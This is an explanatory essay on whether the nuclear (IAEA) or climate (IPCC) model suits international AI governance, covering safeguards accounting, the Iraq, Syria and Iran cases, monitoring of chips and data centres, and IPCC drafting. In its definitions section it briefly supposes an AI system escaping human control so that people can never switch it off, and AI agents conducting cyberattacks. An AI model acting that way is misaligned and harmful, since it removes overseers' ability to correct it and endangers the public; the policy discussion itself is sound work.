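# Nuclear and climate models for governing AI, and whether catastrophic-risk framing distracts from present harms

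## What the proposals say and what the dispute is about

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules and institutions that states share for a technology whose effects cross borders. Few such institutions exist. Since 2023, scientists, companies and politicians have proposed new ones, often modeled on older bodies. Two common models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Fear that AI could one day do harm on the scale of a nuclear war motivates many of the proposals. Critics reply that talk of such catastrophes draws attention, money and law away from harms AI already does. From the start, people have argued both about which institution to imitate and about which harm to worry about.

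### Two older institutions and the jobs they do

The IAEA dates from 1957 and, according to its own profile, *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency*, promotes the safe, secure and peaceful use of nuclear technologies. It also applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It reports states that break their safeguards obligations to the United Nations Security Council.

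The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It is an assessment body, meaning a scientific panel that summarises evidence for governments and makes no rules. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for its 195 member states (IPCC, 2024), but the panel does no research of its own and does not tell policymakers what to do.

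An "IAEA for AI" and an "IPCC for AI" would therefore do different things. An IAEA for AI would verify, by agreed methods, that parties are keeping to an agreement, so states must first have agreed on something. An IPCC for AI would provide a shared account of the facts, which governments can want even while they disagree about everything else. The climate treaties offer a third model, pledge and review, in which states set their own targets and report on them, as under the Paris Agreement.

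*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest early list of what an international AI body might do. It identifies eight functions and sorts them into four possible institutions. Seven of the functions fall under five jobs, which the table lists alongside existing precedents. The eighth is joint research on AI safety, for which the paper suggests an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

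| Job | What the work would involve | Existing precedent | Institution in Ho and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Building expert consensus on risks and opportunities | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Set standards | Writing safety norms and helping states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Verify compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates, licences | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
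| Restrict development | Controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves | US, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Share benefits | Building advanced systems jointly and widening access to them | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

("Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.)

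Ho and colleagues also rated each function against four aims. They gave setting standards a "yes" for making the development and use of AI safe. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, where the nuclear comparison is most ambitious, got only a "maybe" for that aim but a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. The reasoning seems to be that states have strong competitive reasons to go easy on their own developers, so agreements between rivals may eventually need someone to check compliance. The functions also depend on one another. Monitoring compliance requires a standard to check against, and Ho and colleagues speculate that a share in the benefits could give states a reason to join a regime that restricts them.

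Other lists divide the proposals differently. Maas and Villalobos, in their literature review *International AI Institutions* (2023), found seven models in the proposals they surveyed. One of them, stabilisation and emergency response, has no row in the table above. The five jobs are enough for most purposes, but the IAEA does several of them, so a politician who asks for "an IAEA for AI" has not yet said what the agency would do.

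### How the nuclear comparison reached AI policy

Scholars had compared AI with nuclear technology for years before governments took an interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including a 2015 study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison entered high-level politics over about eight weeks in 2023.

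On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. By superintelligence they meant future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which generally means AI with human-level cognitive abilities. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The agency could inspect systems,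 require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies might begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The three also floated a limit on how much frontier capability may grow each year, which would restrict development and so go well beyond inspection.

Altman and his co-authors wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They acknowledged that today's systems also carry risks that need mitigating, but considered those risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies". On a plain reading, the plan would have exempted the products OpenAI was then selling from the agency's oversight.

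Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatories. *Statement on AI Risk* said that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. No leader of Meta had signed. The statement proposes no institution, law or other measure, so a signature is evidence only that the signatory took the risk seriously.

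The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) develops the nuclear parallel much more fully. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He added that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort. The release also says it is crucial to address the negative impacts of AI already felt around the world, so the Center did not ask anyone to neglect present harms, whatever effect the statement had on attention to them.

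On 12 June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states, not the UN secretariat, can create such a body (Global News, *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief*, 2023). Five weeks later, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). These bodies do different work, and he did not choose between them. He also said that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already widely available, AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead the field to a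 degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Guterres was one of the nuclear model's best-known supporters, but the difficulties he described later formed much of the case against it.

### Existential risks, catastrophic risks and present harms

Much of the quarrel comes from people using the same words for different things, so the terms need fixing.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example is an AI system that escapes human control and people can never again switch off or overrule. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Catastrophic risks include existential risks, but also disasters that humanity would survive, such as terrorists using AI to design a chemical weapon and killing a hundred thousand people with it. *Present harms* are harms that AI systems already cause,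 including discrimination, fraud, surveillance and loss of work. One example is the use of an AI tool to put a real woman's face into a pornographic video.

Existential and catastrophic risks differ in size, whereas present harms are defined by when they occur, so the categories can overlap. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure and the UN's peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. Some attacks could be carried out by an AI agent, a program that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If such an attack shuts down a hospital's records, it is a present harm. If the same method would work on a continent's power grids, it is also a catastrophic risk, and an inspector or legislator who dealt with one would have dealt with part of the other.

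Researchers do not always distinguish between the terms used in this debate. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) use "immediate risks" for what others call present harms, and they use "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. They note that immediate and existential risks need not be mutually exclusive, although people often present them as competing concerns in public debate.

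The rivalry is largely one of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested one form of it in preregistered survey experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. They also note that critics often add the charge that talk of existential risk serves the interests of technology companies. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company might profit from such talk even if nobody became less concerned about discrimination.

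The hypothesis predicts *crowding out*, in which a rise in attention or resources for one issue causes a fall for another. Other changes, such as a falling share of coverage, are easily mistaken for it. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles on present harms and 10 on existential risk in one year, then 150 and 100 the next. The share on present harms falls from 91 to 60 per cent, even though the number of those articles rises by half. Present harms have lost coverage only if newspapers would have printed more than 150 articles on them without the talk of extinction, and article counts alone cannot show that.

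### Where the two disputes meet

The harm an agency targets affects whom it inspects, what it measures and who should have a seat. An agency meant to prevent existential risk will inspect the developers of the largest models, which are the ones above the compute threshold. It will measure training compute and test for dangerous capabilities, and the states whose seats matter most will be those that host the developers or make the chips. An agency meant to reduce discrimination and fraud has to look at the employers, banks and police forces that use AI, often with models far below any threshold. It will measure error rates for different groups of people and money lost to fraud. The people who bear those errors and losses, many of them in countries with no large AI developer, have an obvious claim to a seat.

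Afina and Lewis (2023) addressed both disputes in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House. They wrote that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on, whereas in June 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of such a risk from AI. Fear of this hypothetical risk, they argued, was drawing public attention away from documented harms, which fall hardest on ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They also argued that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work on software in any case. They preferred an international body that drew on the IPCC model and included all stakeholders, along with audits and risk assessments of AI products before release, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines.

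These positions fit together well, but none entails the others. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may still conclude that inspectors could never keep track of software, and a person who cares only about present harms may want an agency with all the IAEA's powers and more. Afina and Lewis disagree with Hendrycks about how much evidence of a danger states need before they build an institution against it. Afina and Lewis would weigh existential concerns step by step as evidence comes in, and they warn that moving too fast to control AI could do harm. Hendrycks pointed to pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19, as a reason to build institutions early.

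An institution can also deal with more than one kind of harm. Guterres asked for an approach that would address existing challenges and build the capacity to respond to future risks. That is sensible, but it doesn't set priorities, such as whom inspectors should visit first. OpenAI had warned against watering down the focus on the most powerful systems, which is the opposite worry, that present harms would distract from the risks of those systems.

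One question is whether the older institutions offer a workable model. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful without being a template, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, offers examples of failure, and makes ambitious proposals discussable. One such failure is the Baruch Plan, an early post-war proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz's argument is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but the proposals of 2023 also need practical methods, such as a way to inspect data centres, and the lessons of the Baruch Plan don't supply those.

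Whether the two framings compete may well differ between public opinion and the decisions of funders and legislators. A newspaper reader can easily worry about extinction and deepfakes in the same week, but a foundation with a fixed budget cannot spend the same money on both, and a parliament has limited time for AI bills.

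## How nuclear inspection works and how far it carries over to AI

Nobody has yet run an international AI inspectorate, so people debating an IAEA for AI draw on the history of nuclear control. That history starts in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority far more ambitious than the IAEA. It would own or manage every nuclear activity capable of leading to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

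The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its programme while the United States still had an arsenal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, then working out the controls, and keeping the Security Council veto. Washington saw this as giving up its monopoly in return for a promise. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

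The IAEA began with President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal that states share civilian nuclear technology through an agency, which would also check that nobody used it for military purposes. When the agency opened in 1957, there was no general ban on acquiring nuclear weapons for it to enforce. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 introduced one. States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agreed never to acquire one and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the states that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament.

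The treaty contains the promise, the agency checks whether states are keeping it, and the Security Council and individual governments decide what to do about a state that isn't. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) note in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that the big American plants at Hanford and Savannah River, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, ran without IAEA inspection because they served the weapons programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Whatever inspectors have achieved has therefore been mostly in countries that had already agreed to do without the bomb.

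### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under the usual kind of safeguards agreement, a state first declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. It must also send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a new facility, as the agency's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) explains. Inspectors visit during construction and walk through the building with the plans, looking for features the drawings leave out.

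Next comes bookkeeping. The plant's operator and the agency divide the site into "material balance areas", chosen so that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves an area and everything inside it. From time to time the operator counts what is there and compares the result with the books. The gap is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry, gives the formula:

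MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases, Y the sum of the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The terms in brackets give the amount that should be there according to the books. For sealed items such as fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem. Operators of plants that handle liquids or powders have to measure the material instead of counting it, and since no measurement is exact, a non-zero MUF is normal at these plants.

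The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a planned throughput of 800 tonnes of heavy metal a year, essentially the uranium and plutonium in used fuel. Ehinger and Johnson's figures for a small German plant at Karlsruhe, 300 kg of plutonium from 30 tonnes, suggest that about 1 per cent of Rokkasho's throughput, or 8 tonnes, would be plutonium. The IAEA guidance gives 1–2 per cent as an example of measurement error when operators take samples, and 1 per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg. Inspectors want to notice amounts as small as one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A table in the IAEA Bulletin sets this at 8 kg for plutonium, a tenth of the 80 kg uncertainty.

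If such a plant has 600 kg on its books at the end of the year and inspectors count only 560, the missing 40 kg is five significant quantities. But the measurement error has a standard deviation of 80 kg, so error alone could easily explain the gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors have to set the alarm at about 130 kg to limit false alarms to one year in twenty. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft from the accounts only if the thief took about 260 kg or more.

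That calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors are in the same direction, as they might be if someone had calibrated a tank badly. Errors that vary at random partly cancel out. If the operator measured the year's plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an independent error of 0.2 kg, the combined error would be only 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. Real plants fall somewhere between these two cases, and it can be hard to know where. At Tokai, Japan's earlier and smaller plant, Ehinger and Johnson count the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors as a major problem.

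The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates an earlier claim that the agency's significant quantities for weapons-usable material, the amounts inspectors aim to detect, are about eight times too high. If so, inspectors should be looking for a single kilogram of plutonium, and accounting at large plants falls even further short.

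The agency therefore does not rely on the accounts alone. At Rokkasho it judged that just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks mattered for safeguards, and inspectors watched the operator calibrate the most important ones three times. During commissioning they found that sheaths around the measuring tubes in the tank for dissolved fuel were trapping air bubbles, which caused false pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Although the agency had begun work on the plant in 1987, Ehinger and Johnson wish it had been clearer at the start about what it needed.

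Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep track of what they have already checked. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Cameras record movements, and some send their data straight to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge". As long as the seals are intact and the recordings complete, they do not need to measure everything again. If either fails, they may have to.

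Inspections combine auditing and laboratory work. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, pick items at random, check their tags, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples away for analysis. They look for an empty container in place of a full one, a container with part of its contents gone, or the repeated removal of tiny amounts from a flow of material. Some visits come with little or no notice. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

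These measures check what a state has declared. The agency looks for anything undeclared largely through the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit a wider range of places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up particles left by work with uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and some states have refused it.

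If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-state board of governors. The board can find the state in non-compliance and report the case to the Security Council. The agency's role in enforcement largely ends there. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, stresses that the agency inspects and evaluates evidence but has no authority to intervene. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

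### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Iraq showed how much a state could hide from inspectors who checked only what it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that the Iraqi government had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its open nuclear research. Part of it was close to sites under safeguards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure. The agency did better in North Korea in 1992, when its investigations revealed that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. North Korea still exploded its first bomb in 2006.

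In June 2023, Afina and Lewis argued against the nuclear model for AI on technological grounds, but they called the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq. They credited the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea and, "thus far", Iran.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour. The Syrian government cleared the site before letting inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused the follow-up access they wanted. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against, and the Council took no action.

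Wasil describes a separate Syrian case involving chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects much as the IAEA does, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation. But Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Council, where the nuclear case also stalled.

Iran's case is the longest. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme from the late 1990s, and according to Wasil, whistleblowers exposed it, not inspectors. The agency then investigated and found Iran in violation. In 2006 its board reported Iran to the Security Council, which demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations, and in a 2015 deal Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The system had roughly done its job, though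 slowly, but in 2018 the United States undid much of the result by withdrawing from the deal and restoring its own sanctions.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance again, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. By the end of the month Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency, and the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Iran's reasons, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), were the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. UN sanctions returned later in 2025. That November the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors were back at many of the sites that had not been bombed, but a new war began on 28 February 2026,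 with more strikes on nuclear facilities.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). When Grossi addressed the Council some weeks later, Russia and China voted against putting the item on the agenda. They lost 11 to 2 and could not block it, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

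Iranian officials say that the non-compliance results from the attacks, and that bombed buildings are not safe to inspect. The second point has some force. The first does not fit the dates, if *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, is right that the board made its finding the day before the bombing began. (The Arms Control Association puts the finding in June 2026, but the September resolution cites the text of June 2025.)

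The agency has meanwhile lost track of the material. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the attacks began, compared with the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The widely reported figure of ten potential bombs comes from dividing that amount by 25 kg of uranium-235, the agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks began before they could visit, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

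A confidential agency report that month said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, and Grossi was now asking for "incremental steps" towards their return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency can no longer tell whether Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme, though none of this is evidence that it has.

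In Iraq, the inspectors failed to detect the problem, and the agency could partly fix that with better rules. In Syria and Iran, they did detect a problem, and what followed depended on governments. The states that attacked Iran were also trying to stop proliferation by force, outside the Security Council, and the attacks left inspectors unable to see what was happening there.

### Uranium compared with chips, model weights and algorithms

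An AI agency would have to decide what its equivalent of uranium is. The candidates include the specialised chips developers use to train large models, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the algorithms (the methods for training and running it).

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Weapons-grade material takes large, specialised plants to make | Few firms can make the best chips, but buyers own very large numbers of them | Expensive to produce the first time | Often published, or known to many engineers |
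| Detectability | Radiation, and particles that swabs pick up | No distinctive signature, though big data centres use a great deal of power | A file like any other | None |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced factory | Quick, cheap and leaves the original in place | As easy as explaining them |
| Civilian use | Power, medicine and research, mostly with material unfit for bombs | The same chips serve business, science and armies | One model can do harmless and dangerous work | The same methods serve all purposes |
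| Ownership | States and closely licensed companies | Mostly private companies | Private companies, or anyone who downloads an open model | Companies, universities and the public |

Afina and Lewis base their objection to IAEA-style safeguards on the first three rows. A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without special materials. These materials have measurable signatures, so routine inspections can detect even tiny traces and expose secret work. AI is general-purpose software, and open-source models, which anyone can download, make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training AI can require heavy investment and powerful supercomputers, and their opponents build on this point.

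The objection is right for model weights, because the material balance formula depends on matter being conserved. Plutonium that came in, did not go out and is no longer there must have gone somewhere. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the ending inventory is correct and MUF is zero. Seals and cameras might still help keep people away from the computer that holds the file, but a later inventory will not reveal that a copy was taken.

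Chips suit this kind of accounting better than plutonium does, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. An inspector could count them as she counts fuel rods and expect to find none missing, without the 80 kg of uncertainty at a large plutonium plant. But she could not learn from the count how the chips had been used. A data centre with every chip in its place could be training a weather model or a cyberweapon, so an agency would need some way to check use as well as location.

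Algorithms are the hardest of the three to control, but nuclear safeguards do not control knowledge either. Physicists in many countries understand how a bomb works, so the agency concentrates on the material needed to build one. An agency that counted chips would be taking a similar approach, but a riskier one, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing. The number of chips that counts as a "significant quantity" would therefore keep falling, whereas the 8 kg figure for plutonium, though criticized, has not needed yearly revision.

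Private ownership is only partly a new difficulty for inspection. The first plutonium-extraction plant that IAEA inspectors visited, in 1969, was a commercial plant at West Valley, New York. Its contracts guaranteed how much material it would recover, so customers sent agents to watch the measurements, and the agents eventually took samples for their own laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson trace the IAEA's later procedures back to these checks. Trade secrets still caused trouble. At Tokai, information about the process remained hard to get because the operator's side often considered it proprietary, and one answer was to keep sensitive documents on site under joint control. An AI company has more to lose, because leaked weights are the product itself, but companies have let outsiders check their work when they had a commercial reason to.

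### The case for inspecting chips and data centres

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, imagines an agency that knows where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would make sure that no chips went missing and that nobody carried model weights out on a thumb drive, and would audit the systems inside against agreed standards. Everyone would also have to trust the agency as a neutral judge of the facts. He thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains because there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips) and one ASML (the Dutch company that builds the machines needed to make them).

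That comparison is a little loose, because the nine are states that ended up with the bomb, not suppliers of the means to make it, and TSMC has competitors, including a Chinese one. The point about bottlenecks still holds, and it counters much of what Afina and Lewis say about physical scarcity. Control at a bottleneck works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. For chips already in use, an agency would have to compile a register retrospectively, because nobody kept one. The nuclear record on late starts is discouraging. At Tokai, the IAEA tried to add safeguards to a finished plant, where early attempts proved unusable or inadequate and laying new data lines was nearly impossible. Data centres are now being built without any international inspector having seen the plans.

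Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to follow the top 100, and harder still to follow the top 1,000. He calls a related difficulty the "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale uranium enrichment more easily than they can find out whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli intelligence apparently disagreed on that question about Iran. His AI equivalent is a company that quietly switches off an important safety feature because it slows down research, which an inspector could miss even after counting every chip in the building.

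Brundage also borrows the idea of breakout time, the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away, which gave diplomats time to respond to a violation. He thinks the critical change in AI might take months, hours or even seconds, and nobody knows which. If the interval is very short, an agency that reports to a board that reports to a council would act too slowly to stop that danger, however good its inspectors. It might still be useful for dangers that build up slowly, such as someone secretly building a giant data centre.

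Wasil sets a lower standard for inspection. He considers an agreement under which only a joint international laboratory may work on superintelligence, which would require detecting unauthorised projects elsewhere. He does not expect such an agreement to last forever, but it might give the laboratory 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build such systems safely. By that standard, even the 2015 Iran deal had some value, because it gained time. But he concedes that states created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger obvious, and that experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable danger. Afina and Lewis take a similar view on this point but draw different conclusions from it.

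A harder problem is that the United States and China have the most to inspect. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argued in 2026 that the UN should put technical staff where developers build AI, much as the IAEA works inside nuclear facilities. He admits that neither country has much appetite for this, but replies that the same was true of Washington and Moscow in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the two superpowers agreed to create the agency but did not open their weapons plants to it. An AI agency with the same limits would exempt the leading countries and so inspect very little frontier AI.

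### What a handful of cases can support

Nuclear history offers few cases, and they are not a random sample. Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran are famous because something went wrong. There is probably no public record of governments that decided against diverting plutonium because they expected inspectors to catch them, or of those that cheated undetected. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged states from building them, and there are too few cases to separate these effects from that of safeguards.

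A few cases are enough to refute sweeping claims. Most of the world admits nuclear inspectors, which counts against the claim that rival states will never let inspectors in. Iraq had a clean inspection record while it hid a weapons program, so a clean record doesn't prove that a country is hiding nothing. Cases also show why inspection succeeds or fails, and a nuclear lesson carries over to AI if the same cause is present. Swabs work because of the physics of uranium, so their success is no guide to inspecting AI. Deadlock in the Security Council depends on who has a veto, and that problem would be the same for AI or worse. Syria and Iran needed a permanent member to protect them, whereas the United States and China could each veto measures against themselves.

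Nuclear history is least useful for estimating how long states will have to set up inspections for AI. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the NPT came into force 13 years later, in 1970, and it took another 27 years for the Additional Protocol to correct the weakness that Iraq had exploited. States had that long partly because enriching uranium is slow and expensive. Whether they will have nearly as much time with AI depends on how fast the technology develops and spreads, and the nuclear cases provide no evidence about that.

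## How climate institutions work and which AI bodies copy them

Two AI bodies already resemble the IPCC and none resembles the IAEA, probably because governments can set up a scientific panel without first agreeing on rules. The IPCC has operated for almost four decades, and states have negotiated climate treaties alongside it for most of that time, so the model has a long record to judge.

### How scientists and governments write an IPCC report

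The member governments first approve an outline. They and some observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors. In August 2025 the Bureau chose about 660 people from some 3,800 nominees for the seventh assessment, which is now under way. The authors form three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and each group writes its own report.

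Experts comment on the first draft of a report. Experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a draft "summary for policymakers". The authors have to answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 works and received about 78,000 comments. It came out in August, but its authors could use only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January.

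The governments then meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. Authors attend and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. The governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing individual sentences.

Delegates at these meetings can end up arguing over a single word. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the delegates settled on "discernible". The process makes for cautious wording, but the wording can still change, and by 2021 the evidence was strong enough for governments to approve "unequivocal".

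According to the Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), IPCC reviews carry weight with governments because hundreds of international experts write them and every member state approves them. Approval gives governments a stake in the result, since a minister who calls a finding alarmist has to explain why her own delegation agreed to it. IPCC findings helped put the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them.

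Governments can still back away from findings they have approved. In October 2018 they approved a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. At the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. Approval is still useful because it makes a finding awkward to disown.

Some of the harm is to the summary itself. In 2014, governments removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income from the summary of the report on limiting climate change. The figures stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read.

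The larger problem is how long the work takes. A full cycle lasts five to seven years, and the current one may last longer. Governments have argued since 2024 about when the next three reports should appear. One group wants all three before the "global stocktake" of late 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China are among those asking for more time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states blamed "entrenched interests" instead, as ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) records.

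Both explanations may be right, about different countries. The fast schedule is tight. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that it would leave authors less than three years from their selection to the end of the stocktake's technical phase. Delegates in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed the choices to four. The fastest would have had all three reports out by September 2028, and the slowest would have had the last one out ten months later, in July 2029. They could not agree on any of the four, or on a budget, and the panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. It was the sixth meeting in a row to end without agreement on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

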